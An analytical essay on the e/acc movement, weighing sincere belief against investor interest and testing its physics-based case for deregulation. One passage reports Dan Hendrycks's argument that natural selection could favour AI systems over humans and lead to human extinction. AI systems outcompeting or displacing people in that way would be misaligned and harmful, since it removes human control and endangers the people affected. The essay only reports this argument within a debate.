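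Nadia Asparouhova, a writer who studies the technology industry, thinks e/acc became popular because people in the industry were tired of feeling ashamed of their work. In her account in The New Atlantis, Americans celebrated start-ups and their founders until the mid-2010s. Rising rents in San Francisco and worries about social media were already causing resentment, and after Donald Trump won the 2016 presidential election, many legislators partly blamed technology companies. Workers who had thought they were improving the world had to explain themselves to their friends and families.

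Asparouhova describes several responses. Some workers were remorseful and turned to the problems of misinformation and algorithmic bias. Others blamed a complacent managerial class and joined what became the New Right. The "progress studies" movement sought to remove obstacles to scientific research, clean energy and housing, and another group went into San Francisco politics. She thinks e/acc came from the same search for meaning. Many of the engineers who joined the founders' late-night discussions were frustrated by the bureaucracy of large technology companies, and used false names partly to avoid being discovered by their employers. Verdon, who had quit his job at one of these companies and taken out a personal loan to start his own, said he wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes".

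The commercial account has trouble explaining why many people who did not work in AI took up e/acc, since a wish to protect AI investments cannot have been their motive. Asparouhova also says that adherents look down on people who take a safe, well-paid job at a large company and chase promotions. A campaign for the whole industry would be unlikely to insult so many of its employees.

But Asparouhova and the critics mostly agree about what happened and differ in how they judge it. Ali Breland, in Mother Jones, called the reaction denial, while Asparouhova calls it an overdue corrective. People who want their pride back may be sincere and still be useful to a firm trying to repair its reputation. Asparouhova herself observes that venture funding had crashed from its 2022 peak and that AI gave the industry's morale a critical boost.

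In a later Marketplace interview, *Trump’s election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt* (2025), she said e/acc is "not really a coherent ideology" but almost an umbrella term for smaller subcultures that had formed since the backlash. She thought the label had probably peaked in 2024, as a more general confidence spread through the industry. She also said technologists want government to work better and to remove barriers to experiment, and rejected the idea that they want to get rid of government.

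If she is right, it makes little sense to ask what e/acc as a whole was for. Its subcultures could have different motives, and a critic who alleges marketing would have to say who was doing it. Verdon described a similar structure on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that the movement has no formal organisation and that anyone who dislikes part of it is free to start a "fork", the programmers' word for a new version that develops separately. His example was d/acc, which he described as a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who also likes e/acc, sees it as less loose. Introducing an interview with Verdon in *Ep 76*, he called e/acc "a cohesive framework" and a "cultural counterforce" to movements that spread distrust of technology.

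Some adherents had little money at stake. Giulio Prisco, a writer on futurism, welcomed the movement in *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (Turing Church, 2023). He had been an "extropian" since the 1990s, when a small online community debated how science might extend human life and powers. He is also a cosmist, someone who hopes that intelligence will spread through the universe and transform it. E/acc gave him "similar vibes". He called himself a radical libertarian at heart but more moderate in practice. He said he had looked for reasons not to adopt the e/acc label and had found none so far.

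Prisco agreed with the founders that we should "align with the will of the universe" but thought that explaining life and consciousness would take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. He joked that his own temperament was closer to "slow/acc". His newsletter has paying subscribers, so he had some financial interest, but the essay mentions no stake in an AI company. More importantly, his beliefs are much older than e/acc and older than a16z, one of its backers.

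Prisco's sincerity is good evidence that not everybody in e/acc is selling something, but it is little evidence about the people with the largest audiences. Advertisers want customers who sincerely like the product and recommend it to friends, so a successful campaign can produce sincere followers just as a spontaneous movement can.

The LessWrong post *what is up with e acc* suggests that most adherents were already political rivals of the people who worried about AI, and instinctively took the opposite views when they first heard the worried side's. If so, many adherents meant what they said and had no commercial motive, but they rejected the arguments about AI risk without weighing them.

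### The case against AI in few hands

The same post gives a fair version of the adherents' reasoning, which is that AI is unlikely to go rogue and destroy everyone, but their political opponents are likely to gain control of the industry through regulation. In the 2023 discussion recorded in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, bayeslord described how he came to fear this. He had read a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the possibility that some future invention could let a few people destroy civilisation. In bayeslord's loose paraphrase, Bostrom's remedy was a world government with surveillance of everyone. That outcome began to seem plausible to him during the pandemic, as Sam Bankman-Fried and others who shared Bostrom's worries gained money and political influence. "I just don't want to live in a panopticon," he said, referring to a prison in which guards can see every inmate.

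Verdon made the argument more general on the podcast, where he called the concentration of AI in very few hands one of the biggest risks to humanity's existence, especially if large companies and a government controlled it together. He thought some of the present leaders were good people, but he argued that whoever builds a central system of control also creates a target for worse people to capture. He compared society to a quantum computer, in which engineers spread information over many parts so that damage to one does not destroy the information. His example of the danger was the boardroom fight at OpenAI in November 2023, when a few board members nearly brought down a leading AI company.

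His main remedy was open-source AI, which anyone can download, run and modify. He argued that if the free models stay close behind the best commercial ones, no company can use its lead to dominate everyone else. He also wanted a "separation of AI and state" to prevent government and the largest companies from forming a cartel. He returned to these themes after 2023. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*, a December 2024 interview, covered the case against regulating open-source AI and the idea of a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with the American right to bear arms. The physicist Steve Hsu gave the title "Doomers Power Centralization" to one segment of *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 interview for a documentary.

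Defenders say this position puts them in conflict with the largest AI firms. A company that charges for access to a private model loses customers if a free one is nearly as good. It may also welcome regulation that smaller rivals cannot afford. Verdon told Fridman that he had wanted to call out such manoeuvres by established AI companies, and that many of their executives cared what his online community thought. Andreessen lists "monopolies, cartels" among the enemies in his manifesto. An advertisement for the AI industry would be unlikely to attack the industry's leaders, as e/acc does.

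But those leaders are only part of the industry. Investors in small companies, start-ups that build on free models and new chip manufacturers could gain if the largest firms lost ground. Verdon also complained about the concentration of AI hardware, where Nvidia dominates chip design, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines used to produce them. He proposed exploring radically different kinds of computer, which is also Extropic's business. He may well have founded the company because he believed this, but his opposition to the biggest companies is still compatible with a commercial interest of his own.

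Fridman asked what would stop one company from making a great leap and dominating the market without any help from government. Verdon replied that he expects exponential but steady progress rather than a sudden leap, which should give open-source developers time to keep up. His case against regulation therefore depends on this forecast. If a leading company did get far ahead, a government that had stayed out of AI would have fewer ways to restrain it.

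He also argued that AI could be safe without many rules. He said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for the harm it does, and that customers will not buy an unreliable product if they might have to pay for that harm. He expected independent auditors to appear because buyers would want proof of reliability. Fridman read him a proposal, from a group that included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, that companies and governments should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Verdon called the figure arbitrary and said that each organisation would spend what it needed to compete.

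Liability works well for ordinary harms, but it gives a small company little reason to prevent very large ones. A company with $20 million can lose at most $20 million, whether it causes that much damage or a thousand times as much. Open-source AI makes this worse, because few of the students and hobbyists Verdon wants to have access could pay for a serious accident. Compulsory insurance might help, but it would be another rule, and established companies could afford the insurance more easily.

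The case against concentrated power also limits Andreessen's claim about philanthropy. If a few companies could form an AI cartel, they could charge far more and keep much more than 2% of the value they created. A defender can answer that competition therefore needs protecting, but then the public's large share depends on competition and might require laws against monopolies. Andreessen rules out such a cartel when he writes that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels". Verdon is less confident and thinks a market leader could take the whole market if open-source models fell too far behind.

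## The case that belief and interest work together

Guillaume Verdon may have started Extropic because he believed in a new kind of computer, but owning part of the company also gives him a financial reason to keep believing in it. Belief and financial interest can both be real, although people who ask whether e/acc is sincere or cynical usually assume it has to be one or the other. Critics of the movement emphasise the financial interest, while defenders emphasise the belief.

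Belief and interest can come from different people who support the same law, as when a campaigner makes the moral argument and a business provides the money. Economists have a well-known model of this kind of coalition. Interest can also affect what a person sincerely believes, and psychologists have studied this effect in experiments.

### The preacher and the smuggler

The economist Bruce Yandle introduced the model in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In 1976 he joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations, and was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. He concluded that companies often want regulation because it protects them from competition.

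Yandle's example is a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for it on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want it because it shuts their legal competitors for the day. The regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. He thought such efforts succeed most often when the public has a real worry and the remedy moves money from one group to another, in this case from bartenders to bootleggers. The Baptists do not need to meet the bootleggers or know that they exist.

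The model explains why a law passes, but it can't show whether Sunday drinking does harm. Yandle also accepted that arguments can matter, writing that "people and their ideas do make a difference". In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" (Andreessen, 2023), four months before his manifesto. According to Shin (2023), he wrote it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens society. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI companies and kept out start-ups and open-source software. He expected the bootleggers to get what they wanted and the Baptists to be disappointed. He also suggested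 that anyone who earns a salary or receives grants for spreading alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger.

Whether safety rules serve large companies depends on how the rules work. Suppose a licence for advanced AI models requires $30 million of testing a year, whatever the size of the company. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.3% of it on testing. A start-up with $40 million in revenue would have to spend three-quarters, so it would probably give up, and the large company could then charge more. But if the rule applied only to companies with over $1 billion in revenue, the start-up would pay nothing and the large company would have an expense that its rival avoids. Anyone who accuses a rule of favouring large companies therefore needs to check its text and which version those companies lobbied for. Even a rule that favours them may be worth having if only expensive tests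 can find dangerous faults.

### The bootleggers of deregulation

Andreessen used the model against people who want rules, but it applies equally to people who want to remove them. Yandle wrote that "reform is a burden for some and a relief for others". One of his examples was AT&T, whose telephone monopoly regulators had long protected. The same rules barred the company from newer fields, and the demand for monopoly protection weakened because those fields came to offer more growth and profit than its old business. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by an economist who had served in several administrations, extends the theory to the deregulation of that period. It concludes that the pattern is universal but that the winning moral arguments vary greatly between administrations.

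In an e/acc coalition, the Baptists would be people like Giulio Prisco, who already hoped, decades before the movement had a name, that intelligence would spread through the universe. The bootleggers would be investors in companies that new rules would burden. Andreessen fails the test he set for paid critics of AI, because his firm earns fees and a share of profits from AI investments. He could reply that he would still have a career if the public stopped being optimistic about AI, whereas a professional alarmist depends on public alarm. But this is a difference of degree, since public optimism also raises the estimated value of the shares a fund holds. Either way, calling him a bootlegger does not refute his arguments.

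AI companies can gain from warning about AI, through publicity or rules that burden smaller rivals. Warnings can also cost them money by frightening customers or encouraging legislators to pass stricter rules than the companies wanted. A useful test of their motives is whether they would support a rule that made AI safer without giving anyone a competitive advantage, which a Baptist would still want but a bootlegger would not care about. A similar test for e/acc is a government subsidy for AI companies, which an investor might welcome but a believer in free markets should oppose.

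Yandle's model fits these cases imperfectly because it assumes that the preachers (Baptists) and the sellers (bootleggers) are different people. Andreessen both preaches and sells, and so does an AI executive who warns of catastrophe while selling access to a model. When one person does both, it matters how the selling affects his judgement.

### Land titles and opinions

Rich investors who believe in markets may have believed in them before they were rich. To find out whether property changes beliefs, a researcher would need a case where property was assigned at random, which happened more or less by accident in Argentina.

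In 1981 about 1,800 landless families occupied wasteland on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. They thought the state owned it, but it was thirteen tracts with different private owners. In 1984 the province passed a law to compensate the owners and transfer the plots to the families. Eight owners accepted the money, and five went to court. Families on the eight tracts received legal titles, as did families on a ninth when its owner later settled. The other four cases were still unresolved some twenty years later. Nobody could have known in 1981 which owners would sue, so luck largely decided which families got titles.

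In *Property Rights and Beliefs*, a draft of their study, Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2004) compared 191 households with titles and 122 without. All the households had arrived before the owners made their decisions. The researchers asked them, and 546 people from the city's general population, the same four questions about how the world works.

| Belief | Squatters without titles | Squatters with titles | Buenos Aires residents |
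|---|---|---|---|
| People can succeed on their own | 32.2% | 43.9% | 44.0% |
| Money is important for happiness | 48.7% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| People who make an effort end up better off | 73.7% | 78.5% | 72.6% |
| Other people can be trusted | 29.5% | 41.3% | 47.6% |

The difference on effort was small enough to be due to chance, and the evidence on trust was weaker than that on success and money. The published version, *The Formation of Beliefs* (2007), reported that an index of pro-market beliefs was 20% higher among squatters with titles than among those without.

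The titles had no detectable effect on views about how things ought to be. Both groups gave similar answers when asked whether a faster bricklayer should earn more than a colleague with a larger family to support, and whether a family may occupy land that its owner is not using. If investors are similar, a stake in AI would affect their estimates of how dangerous AI is, or how much regulation costs, more than their ideals.

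Di Tella and his colleagues considered whether the families had learned different things from experience or had adopted beliefs that were useful in their new situation. They leaned towards usefulness, partly because the two groups lived side by side and had access to much the same information. The families with titles had also gained the most from acting together, since a few squatters on their own would have failed, yet they were more likely to say that people can succeed alone. But the researchers did not claim to have identified the mechanism, and suggested that years of failing to get a title might have made the other families less trusting.

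The study is good evidence that acquiring property can change what people sincerely believe. It is weaker evidence that people believe whatever protects their property, because believing that money matters for happiness does not protect the value of a plot of land. Owning a small plot on the edge of a city is also very different from having a billion-dollar fund.

### One lawsuit from two sides

Experiments on bargaining test the effect of interest more directly. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments the two researchers ran with co-authors on how people judge what is fair when they have something to gain. In the legal experiments, they randomly assigned people to be the plaintiff or the defendant in the same lawsuit. Both sides read the same documents and predicted how much a judge had awarded. On average, the plaintiffs' predictions were almost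 twice as high as the defendants'.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes one such experiment with 98 business students. Each pair had half an hour to settle a case in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Every five minutes, legal fees reduced both students' results, which counted towards their course grades. The students also earned a reward for predicting the judge's award accurately, so they had a reason to be honest with themselves.

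In 26 pairs, the students read the case and negotiated. The plaintiff's prediction of the judge's award was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's, a large gap given that the actual award was $30,560, and 65% of the pairs settled. In the other 23 pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap in these pairs was $4,676, and 96% of them settled.

Telling people about the bias did not help. In earlier experiments, participants who knew about it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. The argument over e/acc is similar, in that Andreessen points to the financial interests of safety advocates, his critics point to his, and both sides could be right about each other.

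Babcock and her colleagues cite evidence that the bias affects experienced negotiators of teachers' contracts, not only students who are new to negotiating. Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier research found it in lawyers and law students who act for a client. A person can therefore start with no opinion, accept a job arguing for one side and end up believing the argument.

The experiments show that interest can bias an honest judgement within half an hour. Investors, however, have years to correct their mistakes, and bad judgement costs them money, which should make them more careful in predicting which companies will grow. They have much less reason to be careful in their views on regulation, because an investor who underestimates the danger of AI can earn excellent returns for years before anything goes wrong.

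The remedy that worked was to make the students look for faults in their own case and reasons they might lose. Andreessen did discuss his opponents' fears in the June essay, under headings such as "Will AI kill us all?", but he did so to reject them, not to look for faults in his own case.

### Founders and florists

In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) tested whether people who go into the technology industry already dislike regulation. If interest explained everything, founders would acquire that dislike after they had something to lose. In February 2017 the researchers wrote to 4,245 founders and chief executives of technology companies. They received 691 replies and analysed the 603 from US citizens and residents, most of whom were millionaires. For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636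 members of the public.

Unlike typical libertarians, 83% of the founders favoured higher taxes on people who earn over $1 million a year, and three-quarters had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. But 82% thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and the founders opposed regulation about as much as Republican donors did. Asked to choose between four combinations of policies, 60% wanted the government to tax the wealthy to fund social programmes but not to regulate business tightly, compared with 35% of Democratic donors and 30% of millionaires among the general public.

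The founders' support for higher taxes suggests that they were not just protecting their own money. But much of a founder's wealth is usually in unsold shares, so a tax on income may cost them less than a rule that lowers the value of those shares.

To see whether the founders were defending their own industry, the researchers asked half of them whether it was fair for Uber to raise prices when demand is high, and 93% said it was. They asked the other half about florists who raise prices on holidays, and 96% said that was fair. Among Democrats in the general public, 61% called the florists unfair. The founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating finance, health insurance, and oil and gas, by about the same margin as for drones, self-driving cars and internet data.

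These answers count against the cynical explanation, because a technology founder gains nothing from expensive flowers. They are weaker evidence against the idea that interest shapes belief. Someone who comes to favour free pricing because it suits his company may later hold it as a general principle and apply it to florists too.

The researchers therefore looked at people who had not yet made any money. In 2018 they surveyed students at Stanford, which produces more technology founders than any other American university. Among computer science students, 57% chose high taxes with light regulation, almost the same share as among founders. Only 39% of biology students did. The researchers acknowledge that the computer science students may have been thinking of their future careers, although this would not explain why they wanted to tax the wealthy.

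The results on trade unions were different. Most founders (74%) wanted unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors, but the computer science students held much the same views as other Democrats. The founders' dislike of unions may therefore have developed after they began to employ people. Or perhaps students who dislike unions are more likely to start companies. A survey that followed the same students for twenty years could distinguish these possibilities, but this one questioned each group only once.

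In an interview with Stanford's business school, Broockman said he was sure that self-interest explained at least some of the founders' views. He argues that their earlier values matter too. He and his colleagues collected most of their data five years before e/acc began, so the data can show only that the industry already contained many people likely to agree with e/acc about regulation.

### The tweets of the very rich

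The 100 richest people in technology are harder to survey. When researchers asked all of them for an interview, only one agreed, according to Research Career's *Tech elite views reviewed*. *A class for itself* (Brockmann, Drews and Torpey, 2021) instead used 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified accounts in English, and the same number from ordinary American users. The rich used words related to merit in 4,633 tweets, compared with 2,267 for the ordinary users. The researchers concluded that the technology elite has an unusually meritocratic view of the world.

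Their word list is a weak measure of that view. It includes "great", "value" and "important", and "great" was one of the two words the rich used most often. An executive who announced a great new product would have counted as talking about merit. A separate list of words about achievement gave a similar result, but people who run companies have more reason than most to tweet about achievements, whatever they think about who deserves to be rich.

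Brockmann and her colleagues reject the view that these billionaires are hypocrites. They think the billionaires are devoted to their causes, and suggest that they suffer from "false consciousness", a Marxist term for beliefs that hide people's true situation from them. Marxists usually apply the term to workers, but Brockmann and her colleagues apply it to billionaires who support democracy and do not notice that their own influence undermines it. This is close to the idea of motivated belief. But public tweets and charitable foundations' websites are poor evidence of sincerity, because a person who only wanted to look sincere would write much the same things.

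Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future* (2025) describes a study of technology employees by Gilad Be'ery and Dmitry Epstein, based on European survey data from 2012 to 2020. Software developers were more individualistic and more open to change than the public. Other technology workers, such as support staff, had more in common with managers and professionals outside the industry. Both groups of technology workers depend on the same industry for a living, so its interests alone cannot explain the difference between them. The researchers suggest that part of the difference may come from the large number of young, well-educated, affluent men in the sector.

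Investors also disagree with one another. In *Why AI may not save the world*, a private-equity investor who is extremely optimistic about AI's potential called Andreessen's understanding of AI superficial and argued for taking safety seriously. One exception does little to weaken a claim about how investors tend to think, but it shows that an investor's job does not determine his opinion.

### Elster's objection

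These studies concern individuals, but many critics make the larger claim that e/acc exists because it serves investors as a class. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster objected to this kind of claim in *Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory* (1982). He complained that when Marxists and many sociologists saw that a belief benefited a powerful group, they concluded that the benefit explained why people held it. Almost any belief benefits someone, so a critic who looks for a beneficiary will nearly always find one.

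For Elster, a functional explanation of a belief requires that the belief benefit a group, even though nobody produced it for that purpose and the group does not recognise the connection. The benefit must also lead the group to do something that keeps the belief going. If investors had knowingly paid people to spread e/acc, their plan would explain its spread, and a functional explanation would be unnecessary. Elster thought social scientists hardly ever showed how the benefit kept the belief going.

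The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose reading of Marx was one of Elster's targets, replied that we can sometimes know that a thing's effects explain why it exists before we know how they do. Long before Darwin, people could reasonably think that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. But they had seen many birds, while a critic of e/acc has only one movement, which appeared at about the same time as AI systems that excited investors and everyone else. Without a mechanism, the critic cannot rule out that the excitement produced both the investments and the ideology.

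### How the rich could select an idea

Selection is a plausible way for belief and interest to work together. Rich people repeat the ideas they like, and their attention brings readers, imitators and speaking invitations to the people who promote those ideas, while other ideas remain little known.

Suppose 100 unknown writers each publish a sincere essay that attracts 1,000 readers, and ten of the essays argue for less regulation. Investors, who may also be sincere, share five of those ten, and each of the five gains another 50,000 readers. Those ten essays now have 260,000 of the 350,000 total readers, or 74%, although they make up only a tenth of the essays published.

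The bargaining experiments suggest why the investors would choose those five. A person with a stake in AI may find an argument against regulation convincing for the same reason that a plaintiff finds evidence for his own side convincing. He would then share it because he thinks it is true, without planning to protect his investments. This would meet Elster's demand if sharing the argument still protected him, through lighter rules or larger funds, and so left him more money and attention to spend on similar ideas.

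Selection also requires repeated messages to change minds. *Reality versus propaganda in the formation of beliefs about privatization* provides some evidence that they do. People who gained access to water through a privatised company rated water privatisation 0.8 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. Government propaganda against privatisation almost cancelled that effect. The propaganda worked less well on people who had seen the company's investments for themselves, and few members of the public can inspect the risks of advanced AI that way.

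The known history of e/acc loosely fits this account. The movement began with a tiny audience and became widely known after prominent investors adopted the label. Andreessen's version kept the praise of markets but left out the founders' indifference to whether minds stay in human bodies, as we would expect if ideas lose their less attractive parts when they reach richer supporters. But investors may simply have joined a movement that was already growing.

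To test the mechanism, a researcher would need a list of the ideologies that circulated among technologists in 2022, including those that have since disappeared. Studying only e/acc would leave out the ideologies that failed to spread, so it could not show what set e/acc apart. The researcher could then compare each ideology's audience just before and just after its first endorsement by a well-known investor. If e/acc grew no faster after the endorsements than before, the investors probably made little difference.

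The researcher would also have to show that investors shared ideas because they were convenient, rather than because they were well written or already popular. The comparison should include equally popular ideas that would have cost investors money, such as strict liability or higher taxes on capital gains. It would also help to know what each investor owned. If those with many small AI companies promoted e/acc while those with large stakes in the market leaders promoted licensing, interest would explain the pattern well. If both groups promoted e/acc equally, a shared liking for technology would explain it better.

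## Does the physics support the politics?

Investors may have spread e/acc's arguments because they liked the conclusion, but the arguments could still be sound. The physics is a substantive part of the movement's case if it leads to the founders' policy of leaving markets alone. If it doesn't, the founders must have had some other reason for the policy, and critics who call the cosmic language decoration are at least partly right.

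The founders wrote *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* as a loose list of points. Put in order, their argument runs as follows:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, mostly by giving off heat.
2. Life came from this tendency, and evolution and intelligence are special cases of it.
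3. Companies and states are organisms on a larger scale. Capitalism moves resources to the most useful of them, so it is a form of intelligence.
4. A population adapts faster when its members vary more. Regulation reduces variety, and regulators rely on models too simple for the system they want to control.
5. People should help the process along, so they should leave markets to adapt to new technology.

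### What England's work shows

The notes cite the physicist Jeremy England, who built on a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It compares the probability of a microscopic process with that of the same process running backwards. For matter in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature, the forward process is more likely by a factor of e^(Q/kT), where Q is the heat it gives off, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If molecules give off 5kT of heat as they rearrange, the change is about 148 times as likely as its exact reversal. At 10kT, it is about 22,000 times as likely. Everyday events give off far more heat than this, which is why nobody sees a broken cup reassemble itself.

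The Crooks relation shows how hard a process is to undo, but it doesn't compare two futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, attempted that comparison for a collection of particles that an outside force keeps pushing. They found that an outcome is more likely after a given time if it covers more microscopic arrangements, if lower barriers separate it from the starting point, or if the paths to it give off more heat on average and do so reliably. The founders included only the heat factor when they wrote that the universe "exponentially favors" matter that captures more energy.

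If one outcome gives off 10kT more heat than another and everything else is equal, it is about 22,000 times as likely. But if higher barriers reduce its relative likelihood by a factor of e^12, it is only about a seventh as likely. Perunov and his colleagues admit that calculating the effect of such barriers exactly would require knowing the rate of every possible change in the system. Nobody knows those rates for a society. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) reports that simulations support the tendency toward outcomes that give off more heat when the other factors are held roughly equal.

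An earlier paper, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), calculated the least heat that something must give off to copy itself. England estimated that a bacterium dividing every 20 minutes gives off less than three times this minimum, and found its efficiency remarkable. Copying requires giving off heat, but that does not make giving off heat the purpose of copying. Similarly, every flight from London to New York burns at least a certain amount of fuel, but airlines do not fly in order to burn fuel.

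Physicists disagree about how far that result goes. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derives England's starting relation by another method and defends it as serious physics. In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024), Kolchinsky accepts the general framework but rejects the usual reading of the result. On that reading, the entropy each copy produces must exceed ln(g/δ), where g is the rate of copying and δ the rate of decay. England's formula concerns decay back into the original ingredients. If every member of a population of n had a fixed chance of decaying that way, each copy would have to produce at least ln(g/δ) + ln n, which is impossible because that amount grows without limit as the population grows. A real bacterium breaks down into other substances by a separate process, and Kolchinsky argues that no universal law connects the rate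 of that process to the rate of copying.

The founders also call it "more optimal" to have more living things that use up energy faster. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, found counterexamples in models of biological machinery. One was kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells and runs on a fuel molecule called ATP. When they varied the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar, kinesin worked most efficiently at about 3.5 millimolar. Above that, it dissipated more energy and worked less efficiently. Their model of a biological clock also kept time most regularly at an intermediate level of dissipation.

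*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on LessWrong, accepts England's derivation but disputes applying it to whole planets. People do produce far more heat than a rock of the same mass, as Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, but the sunlight that falls on a patch of ground ends up as heat whether or not a tree grows there to use it first. Mercury takes in roughly as much solar energy as the Earth and has no life. The universe as a whole does not meet England's conditions, because as far as anyone knows, nothing outside it does work on it. And if the aim were to produce entropy, throwing matter into a black hole would produce far more than feeding it to living things.

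Even if physics did favour more intelligent civilisations, nobody could infer from that how fast to build them. Thermodynamics favours graphite over diamond at ordinary pressures, yet diamonds last for billions of years. The formula in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* gives the odds of two outcomes after a chosen time, but it provides no reason to choose a shorter time. A six-month delay for safety tests is compatible with any long-run tendency the formula could describe.

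### From energy to profit

The step from organisms to companies depends on the word "utility". The physics is about energy that can do work, but companies sell whatever customers will pay for, and customers often pay to use less energy. An LED bulb sells because it gives as much light as an old 60-watt bulb for about 9 watts. A believer could answer that people spend the savings on something else that uses energy, and total use does sometimes rise. But that is a claim about consumer behavior, which economists have to test case by case.

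### Fisher's theorem

The founders base their claim about variety on a theorem that the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. They say that average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. The theorem is narrower: the rise in average fitness due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. Fitness here means the number of offspring relative to the population's average, and variance measures how widely it is spread. Additive genetic variance is the part that comes from the separate effects of genes, which offspring reliably inherit.

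A population of 1,000 plants might contain two types that breed true: 500 weaker plants that leave 0.8 offspring each on average, and 500 stronger ones that leave 1.2. Mean fitness is 1. Both types differ from it by 0.2, so the variance is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. The next generation has 400 weaker plants and 600 stronger ones, so its mean fitness is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1.2, or 1.04. The mean has risen by 0.04, which equals the variance. If the two types had left 0.6 and 1.4 offspring, the variance and the rise would both have been 0.16.

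If better soil had caused the difference, the offspring would not have inherited it, and the mean would have stayed at 1. The theorem also covers only the effect of selection. If a new disease lowers every plant's fitness by 0.05, selection still adds 0.04, but the mean drops to 0.99.

The theorem could apply to companies only if they had a measurable fitness, such as their rate of growth. Whatever makes a company grow faster would also have to persist as it expands or as others copy it, and conditions would have to stay steady enough for past success to matter. This is sometimes roughly true. A supermarket chain, for example, can take a better way of managing stock to every new shop. But even then, the theorem would predict only faster growth, whatever the cause. If dumping waste in rivers helped companies grow faster, selection would spread that practice too.

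The theorem also doesn't count against every rule that reduces variety. If a gardener pulled up the 500 weaker plants at the start, the variance would disappear, but the mean would jump to 1.2, much further than a generation of selection takes it. It is hard to know which plants to pull up, and a regulator who wants to ban a dangerous product has the same problem. The case for leaving markets alone therefore depends on how much regulators can know, and Fisher's theorem has no bearing on that.

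Selection also works only if some competitors survive. When a bad restaurant closes, its rivals carry on and may learn from its mistakes, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone. The main dispute between e/acc and the people it calls doomers is whether AI could fail in that way, and a theorem about plants can't settle it.

### From "is" to "ought"

Even if all of this science were right, it would only describe what happens, whereas the founders conclude that people ought to help it happen. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) gives a modest version of this objection, which is that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a moral conclusion. Its example of the mistake is arguing that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. A reader who commented below the founders' notes gave a harsher example, in which a doctor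 declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that the nutrients in her body return to the soil.

The founders could fill this gap by adding a value. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a work on cosmology and ethics that predates e/acc, defends the step from "humans need biodiversity" to "we should promote biodiversity". Most people accept that step because they already think human needs matter. Verdon supplied a value when he told Fridman that we cherish life and consciousness, and so have a responsibility to "scale it in order to preserve it". Many people would agree that conscious life is worth preserving. But then using more energy is only a means of preserving it, and a bad one whenever it puts conscious life at risk.

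The founders avoid this conflict by assuming that whatever wins the competition will at least be conscious. They write in their notes that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning intelligence without consciousness, because the conscious kind would outcompete it. They give no evidence for this, and nobody knows whether it is true.

E/acc's other reply is that resistance is futile. Verdon told Fridman that civilisation will converge on whatever produces the most growth, and that people can either align themselves with this or "get left behind" and go back to the forest. This turns the moral claim into practical advice to join in if you want to survive. The advice escapes the is-ought objection, because nearly everyone does want to survive. But it requires evidence that slowing down is fatal, and there are many options between accelerating and returning to the forest. A country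 that paused AI while its rivals carried on might lose wealth or even a war, but that danger would come from the rivals, and an agreement with them could reduce it.

Joining in might not save anyone either. Fridman raised an argument by Dan Hendrycks that natural selection favours AI systems over humans and could lead to human extinction. Verdon answered that the market selects for AIs that people find useful, much as people turned wolves into dogs. That is a reasonable hope as long as people are the customers, but it means that people are steering the process, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they can't resist it. As the LessWrong post observes, someone who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity, so if people can choose whether to accelerate, physics doesn't force them to.

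### Other policies from the same premises

If the aim is to capture more energy, the physics does not require private ownership. Verdon wants humanity to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use, regardless of who owns the power stations. France built most of its nuclear reactors in the 1970s and 1980s under a state plan. The founders count states among their "meta-organisms", so by their own reasoning such a programme is a success. The same physics could therefore be used to argue for a powerful energy ministry.

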